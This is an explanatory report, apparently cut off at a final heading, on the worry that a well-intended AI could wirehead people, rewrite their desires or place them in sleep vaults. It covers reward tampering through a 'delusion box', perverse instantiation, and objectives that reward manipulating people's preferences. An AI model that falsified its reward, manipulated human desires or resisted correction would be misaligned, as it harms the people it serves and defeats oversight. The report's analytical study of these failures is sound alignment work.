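# Could a friendly AI choose to wirehead or pacify humanity?

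## What the worry is and where it came from

A friendly AI is an artificial intelligence that its designers intend to benefit people. Whether it would benefit them depends on its objective, the quantity it actually pursues. For more than twenty years, writers on AI have worried that a powerful system with a well-meant objective could do something terrible to people for their own good. It might hold them in permanent pleasure, alter their desires until those desires are easy to satisfy, or put them somewhere safe and leave them there. This report calls all of these pacification. A related term, wireheading, has its roots in neuroscience. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that electrical stimulation of certain areas of a rat's brain works as a reward. Wireheading people means producing pleasure by acting directly on their brains instead of by making their lives go well.

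One of the plainest versions of the worry is in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Luke Muehlhauser first published the FAQ in 2011 under another title. It describes a superintelligence (a machine much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) told to maximise human happiness. The machine might find it easier to rewire human brains so that people are happiest "sitting quietly in jars" than to build and maintain a utopia for the hard-to-please brains people have now. It would be competently pursuing the goal its designers gave it, with no rebellion and no malice on anyone's part.

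Gary Marcus gave the popular version a year later, in a 2012 *New Yorker* article. He imagined an all-powerful computer, instructed to maximise human pleasure, that might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. He compared it to a genie that gives people what they ask for but not what they truly desire. Critics know both passages best through Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), which quotes them in order to refute them. Loosemore also complains, with some justification, that the scenarios come from a small circle whose members mostly cite one another. The "brave-hearted souls" whom Marcus praised for working on the problem included the people who had invented or publicised it.

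The idea is older than either text. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a well-meaning team could make a mistake in an AI's goal system and get what he called a false utopia, a state of affairs that people might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been lost for good. Yudkowsky's long dispute with Bill Hibbard, over an AI that learns to recognise human happiness from smiling faces, goes back to a proposal Hibbard made in 2001. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a gloomier joke by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we're lucky, the machines might keep us as pets.

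### Bliss, new desires, or sleep

The jar is a vivid but slightly misleading image because it combines several outcomes. Its occupant feels wonderful, wants nothing else, and does nothing. MIRI uses jars to illustrate what goes wrong with maximising pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or the well-being people report. These objectives differ, and each outcome can occur without the others.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, start from a neuroscientific account in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions, called hedonic hotspots, add to a sensation. An AI could rebuild human brains to add the strongest possible gloss to a sensation that is easy to supply, such as lying immobile on the ground. A person could then lie on a floor and feel, at every moment, as good as a brain can be made to feel. Muehlhauser and Helm also describe a more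 extreme case with no humans left, in which the AI fills the universe with tiny digital minds that each repeat a single pleasurable experience. Matter arranged to hold as much pleasure as possible, and nothing else, is called hedonium.

An AI could rewrite people's desires without making them blissful. Suppose a woman wants to finish a novel and see her daughter grow up. The AI alters her brain so that she wants only to lie quietly on the ground, and she does. Every desire she has is now satisfied, though she may feel little about it either way. An AI that scores outcomes by how many desires people have fulfilled could rank this above a world in which she is still struggling to finish her novel.

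An example of suspension is an AI that is ordered to keep people from harm and puts each of them in a guarded vault, in dreamless sleep, with machines to keep the body alive. Nobody has an accident or grieves. The sleepers feel no pleasure, and their desires are unchanged, so anyone who woke would ask for her old life back. Muehlhauser and Helm give a cruder example, in which an AI that minimises human suffering would find a way to kill everyone painlessly, since without humans there is no human suffering. If that AI were also forbidden to kill, it would be left with something like the vault.

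Separating these pictures matters because people who object to one may accept another. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good could welcome the warehouse but would see no point in the vault. Bostrom lists fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly. If he is right, such a system could bring about any of these outcomes.

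### When the AI wireheads itself

Wireheading humanity is often confused with self-wireheading, in which an AI seizes or falsifies its own reward signal. The clearest theoretical treatment of self-wireheading is Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Its agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, which no real computer could run. A "delusion box" between each agent and the world can change the agent's observations before they arrive. Part of every action the agent takes is a program for the box, which at first passes everything through unaltered.

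An agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1 observes its own reward, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Suppose it gives probability p to the existence of such a box, and expects an average reward of r if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than p, while leaving it alone is worth less than pr + (1 − p), even assuming perfect rewards in every world without a box. So the agent will falsify its input once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is one half, that threshold is two-thirds. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking a fixed goal will also use the box, to forge the observations that count as success, and so will an agent that tries to predict its inputs, because forged inputs are easy to predict. Only an agent that aims to gain knowledge leaves the box alone most of the time, since it can't learn anything about the world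 from signals it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a human drug user, except that the agent keeps its wits and still cares about staying in operation. When they let the environment alter the agent's code, the reward-seeker comes to act, under conditions they call reasonable, just like an agent whose only task is to survive. That could be dangerous to anybody nearby, but the danger has nothing to do with kindness. Once the agent can set its own reward, it no longer cares about human happiness and has no special interest in people's brains.

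An AI that fills jars is in nearly the opposite position. It cares about what goes on in human heads, and it needs accurate observations to bring about what it wants there. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm set aside agents that maximise reward, which may hijack the reward, and discuss agents whose objective assigns value to states of affairs. The best-known remedy for self-wireheading is to make an agent more like the second kind. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that the agent should value features of its model of the world and ignore the raw input, so that a forged signal gains it nothing. He admits that this requires an accurate model, but adds that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first. The proposal offers no protection against jars, because the agent MIRI worried about is one with an excellent model of the world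 and a preference for worlds that contain as much human pleasure as possible.

### The objective and the intended value

Let X be the set of outcomes the AI could bring about, where each outcome is a whole future, not just the next step. Let U be the AI's objective, so that U(x) is the score the AI gives to outcome x. Let V be the intended value, meaning what the designers wanted U to capture, so that V(x) is how good x really is in that sense. An optimiser is a system that picks the x in X with the highest U(x). If it is unsure what its actions will lead to, it takes the action with the highest expected U, which is also how Loosemore describes the kind of design he attacks.

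Let U be total happiness and suppose, with made-up numbers, that the present world scores 6, an elaborate utopia 9 and a planet of jars 10. Suppose V gives the same three outcomes 5, 9 and 0. The optimiser picks the jars, because V is not part of its rule of choice. If jars were technically impossible, and so not in X, the same system with the same U would build the utopia, and people would call it friendly.

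MIRI attributes two features to any superintelligence, and both fit this scheme. "Superpower" means that X is very large and contains outcomes that no designer thought about. "Literalness" means that U determines the choice, whatever the designers hoped for when they wrote it. The scheme greatly oversimplifies by treating V as a single function, since people disagree about what is good. Bostrom leaves open how an AI's friendliness should be divided among different people, let alone other creatures.

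### The dilemma

Many people find the whole worry confused. They reason that if U equals V, and V ranks some achievable future above every bliss loop, then the outcome with the highest U is not a bliss loop, and the AI won't choose one. Making the AI more intelligent only makes it better at finding what people value. If the AI does choose the jars, then U wasn't V, and it is hard to see in what sense the AI was friendly. The same reasoning applies to the rewritten desires and the vaults.

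Loosemore makes a similar argument. He sees a glaring inconsistency in a machine that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable yet believes benevolence might involve forcing people into something violently against their will. He says most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars. Unlike the dilemma as stated, his argument also assumes that a machine clever enough to see what people meant would act on it.

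Yudkowsky and Bostrom both give reasons to think a friendly AI would not do this. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which set out the subject at length, defines "Friendly AI" by outward behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly. On that definition, an AI that wireheaded or pacified humanity would be unfriendly, which settles the question. He also responds to a sceptic who imagines an AI that is asked to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the solar system into computers to do it. He observes that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it already knows that this behaviour is unfriendly. If an AI could fully understand whatever it is in people that makes that judgement, the problem might go away. Bostrom adds that an AI with a friendly top goal tends to keep it, because an agent that wants X would make X less likely by changing itself to want something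 else.

The wording of the FAQ also hints at the dilemma. Loosemore quotes it as warning about a machine with "motivations of benevolence towards humanity", but the text on MIRI's site now has "superficially benevolent motivations". The new wording no longer calls the machine simply benevolent, but the designers still have to switch it on before they know whether its benevolence is real or superficial. That is a good reason to use "friendly" for what the designers intend and to leave open whether U matches V.

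The reassurance therefore depends on conditions that can each fail. The most obvious failure is that U may only approximate V. MIRI remarks that "maximise human happiness" sounds simple because it has few words, yet philosophers and scientists have failed for centuries to say exactly what it means. Designers will therefore fall back on a measurable proxy, and by Goodhart's law a proxy tends to stop tracking the intended value once something optimises it hard.

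Or the AI may change V. If V depends on what people want, and the AI can alter what people want, it can make the world match human wishes by changing either one. David Chalmers, whom Muehlhauser and Helm quote, warned against an AI that fulfils our values by changing them. In 2011, a reader commenting on Muehlhauser's announcement of the original *Singularity FAQ* objected that people want to keep their desires, so rewriting them already goes against V. The answer he got was that this depends on whose desires the AI counts. If it asks whether the people in the resulting world have what they want, the objection fails, because after the rewriting nobody still wants to keep the old desires. If it counts the desires people have on the day it starts up, no one may ever change their mind. When the reader replied that he wants to be able to change his mind, he was told that the AI then has an incentive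 to influence the change, perhaps just through extraordinarily convincing conversation.

V may also have no definite value for outcomes this strange. Minsky wrote in 1984 that our goals themselves are ambiguous, and that we flatter ourselves when we think our wishes are clear and only hard to express. Human judgements about what is good developed around ordinary lives, so people asked to compare a thousand years of engineered contentment with an eventful century may find that they have no settled view for an AI to learn, or several that conflict.

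Finally, V on reflection might favour bliss. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises proposals to solve the problem of friendly AI by programming a machine to maximise pleasure. *Most people say they wouldn't choose the pleasure machine*, a comment on the post, summarises the argument for doing so: people intrinsically desire only pleasure, a friendly AI should maximise whatever people intrinsically desire, and therefore it should maximise pleasure. The commenter thinks the argument fails and wonders who makes it. But hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most pleasure, has living defenders, and present-day disgust at the jars is weaker evidence against them than it seems. MIRI asks readers to imagine that the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it the most progressive morals of their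 time. Yudkowsky's answer to the problem of giving an AI the morals of its time is coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and no one can say in advance that such people would reject the jars.

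## How maximising happiness leads to pleasure loops

Suppose a team decides that its AI should make people happy. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses happiness as an example of a value a programmer might want to promote, and observes that the programmer then needs a utility function, or objective, that captures it. A computer has no built-in concept of happiness, so the objective has to refer to something a computer can work with. Smiles are easy to detect. People's reports about their own lives seem closer to happiness, a signal in the brain closer still, and felt pleasure closest of all. But an AI can score well on any of these measures by taking a shortcut the designer didn't intend, which in the case of felt pleasure is MIRI's jar.

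### From smiles to felt pleasure

John Danaher's 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies discusses Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. Its programmers imagine it telling jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile, which takes less effort. When the programmers rule out direct interference with the facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies the goal as written in a way that defeats its programmers' intent. Danaher's explanation is that people have innate and learned filters that keep bizarre options from occurring to them, and an AI may have no such filters.

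Using electricity to force facial expressions is an old technique. In the 1840s, the Paris physician Guillaume Duchenne produced recognisable expressions on freshly severed heads by applying electrodes to their faces, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Facial Expressions Electrified* recounts. An AI that judged happiness by counting smiles would therefore not need to keep people alive. Technology Networks' *Smiling Unlocks Our Perception of Happiness* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Sebastian Korb and his colleagues used a painless current to make volunteers smile briefly and uncontrollably. Faces then looked more joyful to the volunteers. A forced smile does affect how people see emotion, but this does not show that it makes their lives go well.

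Smiles are a reasonable proxy for pleasure. Newborn babies relax their faces and lick their lips at a sweet taste on their first day of life, and rats make similar movements. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, a review of the neuroscience, treat such movements as a serious measure of pleasure in animals that can't talk. The measure works because experimenters change the taste or the brain and then observe the face. An AI that maximises smiles has no reason to avoid manipulating the face directly, which could produce smiles without pleasure.

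If an AI is told to maximise people's average answer when asked how happy they are, it could bribe them, frighten them, or take control of the muscles they speak with. It could also change what they compare their lives with. Berridge and Kringelbach mention that two people can rate the same stimulus differently because one of them has felt a wider range of sensations, such as the pain of childbirth or a severe injury. An AI might therefore raise the scores more subtly by giving everyone a week of agony to compare their ordinary days with.

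Defining happiness as a brain signal makes it harder to fake from outside, but an AI could still change the signal directly. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a broader definition that covers anything that functions as a reward signal, in a human brain or in a digital mind. The AI could then create trillions of tiny minds, each running its own signal at the highest number it can hold. This would meet the definition even if none of those minds enjoyed it.

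The remaining target is felt pleasure. Bostrom describes an AI that is told to make people happy and implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, keeping them in a permanent "bliss loop". Muehlhauser and Helm allow for a milder outcome, in which the AI adds the strongest possible pleasure to every sensation people have. Somebody in that condition might still go for walks and argue about politics, and enjoy all of it. But those activities take resources to provide, and the AI can produce the same pleasure per moment in people lying on the ground. The pleasure is real, unlike the counterfeits the AI produces when given the other targets, but it comes without the other things the designers assumed would come with it.

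### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the choice with a thought experiment. An unstoppably powerful genie appears and says it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce with great precision throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states in its presence. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what its master tells it, polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

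A genie given hedonistic utilitarianism would fill the universe with tiny minds on a loop of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm blame this on the genie's superpower and literalness, the same traits MIRI attributes to any superintelligence. Both traits are necessary for the disaster. A literal genie with only ordinary human powers would have to make people happy by showing them a good time. A genie with unlimited power that cared about what the request left unstated would presumably do something similar on a larger scale.

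Muehlhauser and Helm chose to make their genie literal, so the story is no evidence that a real AI would be. Yudkowsky and Hibbard's dispute over smiling faces is partly about whether one would. Muehlhauser and Helm offer the story as an "intuition pump" to draw out what people think of a moral theory when something carries it out, and they admit that nobody can predict exactly what a pleasure-maximising machine would do. Even so, the pleasure case requires less literalness than the smile case. An AI that paralyses faces into smiles has obviously missed the point of smiling, whereas one that maximises pleasure may be doing just what a sincere hedonist asked for.

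### Does stimulation produce pleasure?

The bliss loop also assumes that a machine could produce pleasure by stimulating the right part of a brain. People usually cite Olds and Milner's rats, which would work to deliver current to certain sites in their own brains. The sites were typically in the lateral hypothalamus, or elsewhere along the path that carries dopamine from the midbrain to the forebrain. Olds wrote in 1956 that a hungry rat often ignored available food to keep stimulating itself, and he called the sites pleasure centres.

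The rats would work for the current, but they couldn't report how it felt, so the experiments didn't show that they enjoyed it. In his last publication, in 1977, Olds asked whether anything like pleasure was common to all these sites, and said the question was unanswered and deserved further study.

Some human patients received electrodes in the 1950s and 1960s, and unlike animals, they could describe what they felt. The psychiatrist Robert Heath described institutionalised patients who had a button for stimulating their own brains and typically pressed it avidly. Berridge and Kringelbach reviewed this literature and concluded that most "pleasure electrodes", in people as in animals, increased motivation without causing true pleasure. They suggest that people can mistake motivation for pleasure, because a surge of motivation makes everything around them look more attractive. Their reading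 is plausible, but it reinterprets decades-old accounts of people with serious psychiatric illnesses. Heath's target area also covered seven brain structures, at least two of which contain spots that intensify pleasure in rats, so some of his patients may well have felt pleasure.

The reinterpretation rests on a distinction between wanting and liking. Wanting is the motivation to get a reward, and liking is the pleasure of having it. People confuse the two because they usually occur together, but Berridge and Elliot Valenstein separated them in a 1991 experiment. Current in the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat at least four times as much as normal. The rats didn't show more of the facial reactions that go with a sweet taste, which suggests that the current hadn't made the food taste better. If anything, they gaped and shook their heads at pure sugar, as rats do at something bitter. Berridge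 and Kringelbach concede that the current could still have produced some private pleasure unrelated to the food.

This evidence suggests that the intravenous dopamine drip Gary Marcus imagined wouldn't reliably produce pleasure. Roy Wise, who proposed in 1980 that dopamine produces pleasure, had given up the idea by the mid-1990s. Rats with only about 1% of their normal dopamine neurons left in the relevant systems react to sweetness as happily as before. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still give sweet tastes normal ratings. L-DOPA, a drug that increases dopamine in the brain, doesn't change people's pleasure ratings. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses of drugs that mimic dopamine develop compulsions to gamble, shop or pursue hobbies, typically without reporting intense pleasure. Cocaine seems to be a counterexample, since it raises dopamine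 and feels good, but Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the pleasure may come from the brain's own opioids, which cocaine also releases.

Opioids act on the hedonic hotspots. A hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain and might be a cubic centimetre in a human's. Injecting an opioid into the hotspot of the nucleus accumbens, a structure in the forebrain, at least doubles a rat's pleased reactions to sugar. Injecting dopamine there makes the rat want food more without changing how much it likes it. Injecting the same opioids into a "coldspot" towards the back of the structure halves the pleased reactions. At some sites in the nucleus accumbens, a drug that blocks excitation makes a rat seek food in a quiet, familiar room, but under bright lights and loud rock music it makes the same rat behave as though a predator were near.

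Whether stimulation produces pleasure or only craving therefore depends on the brain region, the chemicals involved and sometimes the surroundings. For a friendly AI, the result depends on how its programmers defined happiness. If they defined it as dopamine activity, the AI could fill the world with people who crave constantly and enjoy very little, and still score highly on its objective. If they managed to specify felt pleasure, a competent AI would target the hotspots instead of dopamine. The distinction between wanting and liking makes the popular picture of the jars inaccurate, but it doesn't refute the argument that maximising happiness could lead to them.

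However, doubling a rat's enjoyment of sugar for the length of an experiment is far short of permanent ecstasy. In *The Affective Core of Emotion*, Kringelbach and Berridge (2017) describe pleasure as running in cycles of appetite, consummation and satiation. In their earlier review, they also suggest that continual drug use may dull the opioid system, so that an addict comes to like a drug less while wanting it more. An AI that wanted people in unbroken bliss would probably have to rebuild those mechanisms. Nobody has shown that this can be done in a brain that otherwise stays human, or found a reason why it can't.

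### How hedonium arises

Most of the human brain seems to do things other than produce pleasure. Surgeons in the 1950s removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobes of thousands of patients, who kept most of their capacity for pleasure as far as anyone could tell. Berridge and Kringelbach also cite a six-year-old boy, born with almost no brain tissue above the thalamus, who smiled when people spoke to him and giggled when they played with him. If pleasure needs so little of the brain, an AI that maximised it by creating whole people would use most of its resources on memory, language and planning, which add no pleasure. It could produce more pleasure by building only the parts of the brain that feel it.

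This reasoning ends in hedonium. David Pearce, in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, who calls it utilitronium, thinks that classical utilitarians seem committed to making it out of all accessible matter and energy, human and nonhuman animals included. They would then have to send self-replicating probes across the galaxy, at close to the speed of light, to make more. (Whether the result would be good is another matter.)

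The calculation could be wrong because, in ordinary people, a pleasure reaction sometimes occurs without any conscious feeling. Berridge and Kringelbach distinguish the "liking" that they measure, a reaction in the brain or on the face, from the feeling itself, which may need additional machinery. An AI that missed this distinction could cover a galaxy in circuits that react as if to sugar but feel nothing. To avoid that, it would have to build any additional machinery that consciousness needs, and no one knows how many resources that would take.

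### A worked budget

Suppose the AI has 1,000,000 units of resources and aims to maximise the sum of everybody's pleasure. In this invented example, an ordinary life uses 100 units of resources and contains 10 units of pleasure. Keeping a person in bliss uses 10 units of resources and yields 50 of pleasure. A minimal mind uses 0.01 and yields 1.

| Use of the budget | Cost of each | Number | Pleasure in each | Total pleasure |
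|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lives | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| People held in bliss | 10 | 100,000 | 50 | 5,000,000 |
| Minimal minds | 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 1 | 100,000,000 |

The minimal minds produce the most pleasure from the same resources, although each has only a tenth of the pleasure in an ordinary life. They yield 100 units of pleasure per unit of resources, compared with 5 for bliss and 0.1 for ordinary lives. The real figures might be very different, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, take seriously the possibility that mass-produced digital minds could collectively benefit so much that they would have superhumanly strong claims to resources.

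Most people would want to forbid this, and an obvious rule is that the AI may not create new minds and must look after the 10,000 people who already exist. Total happiness is 100,000 if they lead ordinary lives and 500,000 if the AI puts them all in bliss, which uses only a tenth of the budget. So a ban on hedonium removes the option that scored higher than wireheading, but it doesn't stop the AI from wireheading people.

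Pearce suggests a compromise in which hedonium fills the universe outside an island of intelligent, very happy beings. He expects most objectors not to care, just as few people today would mind if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon into hedonium. But the AI in the example would have no reason of its own to respect the island. Every unit it uses for ordinary life there produces 99.9 less pleasure than it would if used for minimal minds.

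### What the result depends on

In this example, keeping a person in bliss takes fewer resources than supporting an ordinary life. There is some reason to expect this, since a person who never gets up needs food and warmth but no schools, transport or company. But looking after such a person also takes resources. Pearce argues that uniform pleasure is incompatible with intelligence, because intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad. A population in unvarying bliss couldn't run its own farms or hospitals, so the AI would have to run them.

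However, an AI that may choose how many people there are will prefer bliss even when it takes more resources than ordinary life. Bliss yields five times the pleasure, so it produces more pleasure in total as long as it takes less than 500 units per person, five times what ordinary life takes. The ban on new minds lowers this limit to 100 units if the AI must also keep all 10,000 people alive. Ordinary life for everyone already uses the whole budget, so above 100 units the AI can't give anyone bliss without leaving someone else short. At 100 units or less, it can put everyone in bliss, and it will.

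The example also assumes that pleasure adds up across minds. An AI that maximised average pleasure would reject the minimal minds, which average 1, but it would choose bliss at 50 over ordinary life at 10, even with no ban in place. The value of hedonium also depends on whether identical experiences count separately. Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in the same conscious state contain two experiences or one. If the answer is one, a hundred million identical minds are worth no more than a single mind, and the AI would have to make each slightly different for it to count.

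Neither change helps the 10,000 people. Giving extra pleasure less weight the more a person already has doesn't help much either. If the objective adds up the square root of each person's pleasure, bliss still scores higher, at about 70,700 to 31,600. Only a cap on how much pleasure counts per person makes a difference. An AI that ignored all pleasure above 10 per person would score both futures at 100,000 and have no reason to prefer either, unless it had some other use for the resources that bliss saves.

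These results depend most on the assumption that nothing except pleasure counts. Suppose the objective also gives each life a bonus for its variety, and a life spent in a single repeated sensation gets none. With the ban in place, the bonus has to exceed 40 per person for ordinary life to score highest. Without the ban, it has to exceed 490 to beat bliss and 9,990 to beat the minimal minds. Designers could choose a large enough bonus, but the AI would then look for whatever counts as variety and takes the fewest resources. In a 2013 passage that Danaher quotes for IEET, Yudkowsky imagines an alien species that shares nearly all human values but is much less prone to boredom. He suggests it might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience, with the pixels a slightly different colour each time.

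## How satisfying desires leads to rewriting them

Muehlhauser and Helm think a superintelligence whose goal was to satisfy as many human desires as possible could probably score higher by rewiring people than by building a utopia around the desires they have now. This goal seems safer than making people feel good, because few people want to spend their lives in a jar and the AI would lose points for putting them there. Deceiving people wouldn't help it either, since Muehlhauser and Helm count a desire as satisfied only when the thing desired really happens. If a woman wants her friends to like her, a convincing illusion that they do doesn't satisfy her desire.

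Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why an AI built to satisfy people's desires might rewrite them. First, people's desires are incoherent, so no world could fit them. A man who prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city and the city to the sea will want to be somewhere else wherever the AI sends him, but the AI can replace his preferences with ones it can satisfy. Second, different people's desires conflict. If two candidates want to win the same election, one will be disappointed unless the AI changes what one of them wants. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine the AI rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground, which people can do without getting in each other's way.

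Both reasons apply even to an AI with unlimited resources. A pleasure-maximising AI might keep people in jars because ordinary lives require too many resources. But an AI that satisfies desires could have all the resources it needs and still find that the best possible utopia leaves a tenth of people's desires unmet, because those desires contradict themselves or each other. Rewriting them would let the AI satisfy every desire.

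In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers warned that an AI with the goal of fulfilling human values, whatever they are, might do so by changing those values. Designers could instead make the AI value particular things, such as peace or scientific progress. It would then gain nothing by changing what people think of those things, but it might pursue them at people's expense.

### Ten periods

Suppose an AI looks after one woman for ten periods. It can satisfy her present desires at no more than 0.6 per period, where 1 is complete satisfaction. It could instead spend one period rewriting her desires, which scores 0, and then satisfy the new ones at 1 for the remaining nine. If the AI judges each period by the desires she has at the time, rewriting scores 9 in total and leaving her desires alone scores 6. But if it judges every period by her original desires, rewriting scores 0, because her new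 life contains nothing she originally wanted.

Serving her present desires better only delays the point at which rewriting them scores higher. If the AI can satisfy them at a rate s, then over T periods rewriting them scores T − 1 and leaving them alone scores sT, so rewriting scores higher once T exceeds 1/(1 − s). That takes three periods when s is 0.6 and eleven when s is 0.9. An AI that expected to look after people for centuries would have to satisfy their present desires almost perfectly to have no reason to change them.

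Judging futures by her original desires protects her from this, but it also gives the AI a reason to stop her from changing her mind. Suppose that after five periods she would have a child and come to want a different life, which the AI could satisfy at 0.9. She would be glad of the change. Judged by her original desires, a future with the child scores 3 for the first five periods and nothing for the rest, while a future in which the AI prevents the change scores 6. Judged by her desires at the time, the future with the child scores 7.5, and the AI would be right to welcome it, but under that same rule the AI would have rewritten her desires.

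### A model of changing rewards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the problem, starting with an everyday example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She approves of what the assistant did, although the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified.

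Researchers usually describe an AI's decisions with a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same, so the model cannot represent a person who changes her mind.

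Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. In their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, the world has a state s and the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both states at once. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score she would give in cognitive state θ to an action a that takes the world from s to s′. She can score the same step differently in different cognitive states, so the designer has to decide which state's scores to use.

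Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at the time, converting him totals 100 over three steps and leaving him alone totals 30. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

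They also prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can have one of two sets of desires, only the AI can move her from the original set to the new one, and she can't go back. When the AI is scored by the desires she has at the time, changing them is optimal over a long enough period if the AI can get a higher long-run average score after the change than it ever could without it. The ten-period example is such a case.

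### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Each corresponds to a different notion of alignment with someone whose desires can change.

| Objective | How it works | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Scores each step by the person's desires at that step | Rewards changing her desires to ones that score higher |
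| Final reward | Scores every step by her desires at the end | Ignores any objection she had earlier |
| Initial reward | Scores every step by her desires at the start | Can block later changes of mind, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores each step by the desires she would have had without the AI | Can push her in the same way, and gives no credit for helping her improve on those desires |
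| Myopic reward | Looks only at the current step, scored by her current desires | Allows any influence that pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | Scores every step by one set of desires that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose, and the AI may still lead her away from the desires they chose |
| Constrained real-time reward | Uses real-time reward, but only allows policies that leave her desires to develop as they would have without the AI | May allow little except doing nothing |
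| ParetoUD | Only allows policies that every set of desires she could come to have rates at least as highly as inaction | May allow nothing except inaction |

The objectives in the first six rows can all lead to unwanted influence. The last two prevent it but often make the AI too cautious to help.

Final reward permits conversion even more easily than real-time reward does. Under real-time reward, Bob's AI takes an initial loss of 100, so converting him is worthwhile only over at least three steps. Under final reward, a single step is enough, because only the converted Bob judges the result.

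Initial reward can give an AI a reason to influence people, even though the AI gains nothing from desires it instils later. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that scores outcomes by this ambition will push him into poetry. Derek finds that he hates the life and now scores it at −10 a step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his being a poet still scores well by his original desires. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, since without the AI Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet and never found out what it was like.

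The natural shifts reward does well in the ten-period example. It gives rewriting a score of 0 and lets the woman have her child and change her mind. However, the AI has to know who she would have become if it had not existed. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, and it would be even harder to define in a society where everyone has grown up with such systems.

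A system trained with myopic reward would also leave her desires alone, because changing them brings no reward in the period when it happens. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a reader's attention today and makes her trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a system that looks only one step ahead will keep choosing it, while one that looks further ahead may stop. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. No choice of horizon prevents both slow and quick manipulation in every case.

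Privileged reward works if the designers pick the right desires. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an attempt to say which those are.

The UD in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies if its expected total is at least as high as that of inaction when judged from every cognitive state the person could reach. The AI then picks a qualifying policy that it can't improve by one of these standards without making it worse by another. Any set of desires the person could come to have can therefore rule out a policy, even if only the AI could give her those desires. An AI powerful enough to instil almost any desire could instil one opposed to nearly anything it might do, and the mere possibility of that desire would forbid the action. So this safeguard becomes less useful as the AI becomes more powerful.

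A defender of real-time reward might say that Bob's figures are wrong. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 penalty should grow with the time he would have to live as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own figure, and the two could keep raising their figures forever. They also note that real-time reward assumes that satisfaction before and after a change is comparable, which philosophers dispute. The ten-period example makes the same assumption when it counts fully satisfying the new desires as equal to fully satisfying the old ones. That is a good reason to distrust the 9 to 6 result, but an AI that scores by present desires can't total its score without some such comparison.

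The examples are tiny and their scores are invented. They prove that each objective can fail, but experiments are needed to show whether trained systems do shift people's preferences. The model also makes the designers' task easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes that they know exactly what a person wants now and how every action would change it.

### Parfit's drug

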